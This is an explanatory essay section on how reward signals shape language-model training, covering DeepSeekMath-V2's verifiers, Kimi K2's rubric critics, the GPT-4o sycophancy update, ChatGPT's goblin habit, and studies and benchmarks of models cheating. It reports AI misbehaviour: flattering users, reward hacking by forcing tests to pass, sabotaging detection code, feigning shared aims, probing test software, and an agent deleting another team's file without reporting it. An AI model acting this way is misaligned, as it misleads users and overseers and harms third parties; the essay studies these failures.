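JURY-RL could confirm only answers that a system could state and prove in Lean. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a model on proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where no program can confirm that an argument is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes what human experts, a verifier and a proof writer each contributed.

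The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, and an earlier DeepSeek model attempted them. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier, also a language model, learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's prediction.

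The verifier could exploit this reward. It received full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even when the fault it described did not exist. Experts therefore also graded some of the verifier's analyses, and a "meta-verifier" learned to predict those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average grade from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier's grades were used both in the reward and to measure the improvement, so the increase does not prove that experts would have found the analyses more truthful.

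The proof writer started as a copy of the verifier. Shao and colleagues noticed that when it judged its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for an honest assessment as well as for a good proof:

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m is a grade for the writer's written assessment. If m is 1, the rewards are as follows.

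| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer gives the same score | Writer claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The writer gets more reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and even more for fixing it. But all these rewards depend on the verifier's score, so if the verifier misses a fatal error, the writer gets the full reward for submitting a bad proof and calling it correct.

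As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the researchers alternated between the two tasks. Each round trained the verifier first and then the writer. Experts initially labelled the new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses, but in the last two rounds an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the fault is real.
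3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives the vote, it receives 1.

Repeating the analysis catches faults that the verifier detects only some of the time. If one analysis has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier never detects that kind of fault, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier trains on that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures.

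The best evidence that the verifier stayed reliable is how experts graded the model's competition proofs after training. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. To do so, it generated 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. A model that had mainly learned to write flawed proofs that its verifier accepted would not have scored so well with human graders.

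The writer therefore improved without an external reward, although the verifier had learned from external information, namely expert scores. The experiments do not include a writer trained against a fixed verifier, so they do not show how much the alternation helped. Proofs are also a favourable case, because a critic can point to a specific faulty step and someone else can check it.

### Judging answers that nobody can prove

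Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, faced a harder version of this problem when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025, because it also used reinforcement learning for creative writing and open-ended questions. K2 first learned from existing preference datasets how to judge responses. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several responses to each request and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics describe general values such as clarity, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. A third group, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbids a response from opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good.

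K2 also trained on tasks with checkable results, including mathematics problems with known answers, logic puzzles and programs with tests. Moonshot kept updating the critic with responses to these tasks. The outside check applies only to such tasks, and the company relies on the improvement carrying over to essays and advice. Moonshot's description of the method includes no measurement of how much carries over. Correcting the critic on mathematics might make it more careful in general, but those corrections provide no information about whether a particular story is dull.

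Moonshot's rubrics also contain an error that such updates would not fix, because even a critic that applied the rubrics perfectly would reward unjustified confidence. The rubrics discourage disclaimers and hedging and favour a single direct answer, and Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty when a question is ambiguous.

K2's training penalizes distance from the previous policy rather than from the starting model, so small reward advantages can compound over updates, as they do under repeated majority voting. With a penalty strength of 1, a rare behavior that earns 0.1 more reward than average becomes about 10 percent more common after one fully optimized update and about 20 times as common after 30.

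DeepSeek has since made a similar choice for its general models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer uses reward models that output a single number. Rules and test cases still score tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. People supply the rubrics and a "minimal set" of annotations. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust but gives no error rates.

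DeepSeek used these rewards to train separate specialists, for example in mathematics and programming. It then trained the final model to match the token probabilities of more than ten such teachers on the final model's own responses. This last stage has no reward for the model to exploit, but the model can still pick up habits that the teachers learned from their rewards. If one teacher shows a habit 90 percent of the time and another shows it 1 percent of the time, the final model best matches both, weighted equally, by showing it 23 percent of the time. If it mainly follows the teacher relevant to the task, as DeepSeek intends, it copies that teacher's habit almost completely.

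### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a mixed reward occurred in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had not rated the responses that the policy wrote during training, so a learned model presumably predicted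 the ratings.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company gives no weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the older signals score a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If user feedback has 25 percent of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.25 points. At 40 percent, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has become less accurate.

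OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update:

- Offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy.

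OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the reward also used. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour a flattering model. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

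The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

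The incident shows that people's real reactions can be a harmful source of reward, even though they are external information. It is unclear how much of the harm came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Separating the causes would require retraining the same model, leaving out one change at a time.

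### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI traced a more trivial habit, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, to a particular reward. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered at the time accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of those mentions.

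To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style scored the responses with these creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. This kind of comparison can reveal a reward's bias towards a word even when the true reward is unknown. However, somebody first has to notice the word, and most undesirable habits are harder to spot than this one.

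The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only within it. OpenAI explains that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere, especially when developers reuse the model's responses as examples to imitate or as preference data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, says the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But removing a faulty reward is not enough once its effects have entered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

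### What a model learns from hacking its tests

A model that learns to cheat its reward may also behave worse in unrelated situations. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit with a success signal before any test could fail. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to such tricks.

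The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Further training on human preferences with ordinary chat requests made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. This looks like another coverage problem, since the corrective training did not cover agent tasks.

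When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The effects of a faulty reward can therefore depend heavily on how training presents the task. A later Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

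The 2025 experiment does not measure how often production training causes such misbehaviour, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model the tricks in advance. The reward came from program tests rather than a learned reward model, so an external reward can also cause this misbehaviour when it is easy to cheat.

### Cheating rates in finished models

Outside organizations now measure how often finished models cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in which an agent does ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent had to free up space in a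 shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

The table gives the average share of runs with cheating for eight of the models, using data from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and press reports in December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
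| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Different kinds of behaviour can also produce the same average over scenarios. A model with a rate of 8 percent might cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or occasionally in all of them. The first pattern would suggest that the model uses a few specific tricks, and the second that it has a general tendency to cheat.

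Rates also depend heavily on the test. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of cybersecurity test runs across five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the test software for answers. AISI used a language model to detect these attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

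Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more with such warnings. Each model's training was the same under every prompt, so a cheating rate cannot directly measure the errors in the rewards used to train it.

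Even on the same test, a high rate of cheating could have several causes. A learned reward model may have given cheating high scores, or the model may have trained on program tests that were easy to pass by cheating, as in Anthropic's experiment. It may also have learned to cheat from another model's responses. A low rate could mean that the rewards were accurate, or that later training penalized cheating that earlier rewards had encouraged. AISI likewise thinks that cheating depends largely on the training techniques used, including alignment training, and not only on the model's capability.

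Attributing the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent to reward-model error would require knowing which rewards each developer used, which cheating responses those rewards favoured and what other training followed. The most direct test would be to retrain one of the models with only the reward changed and rerun the same 25 scenarios.
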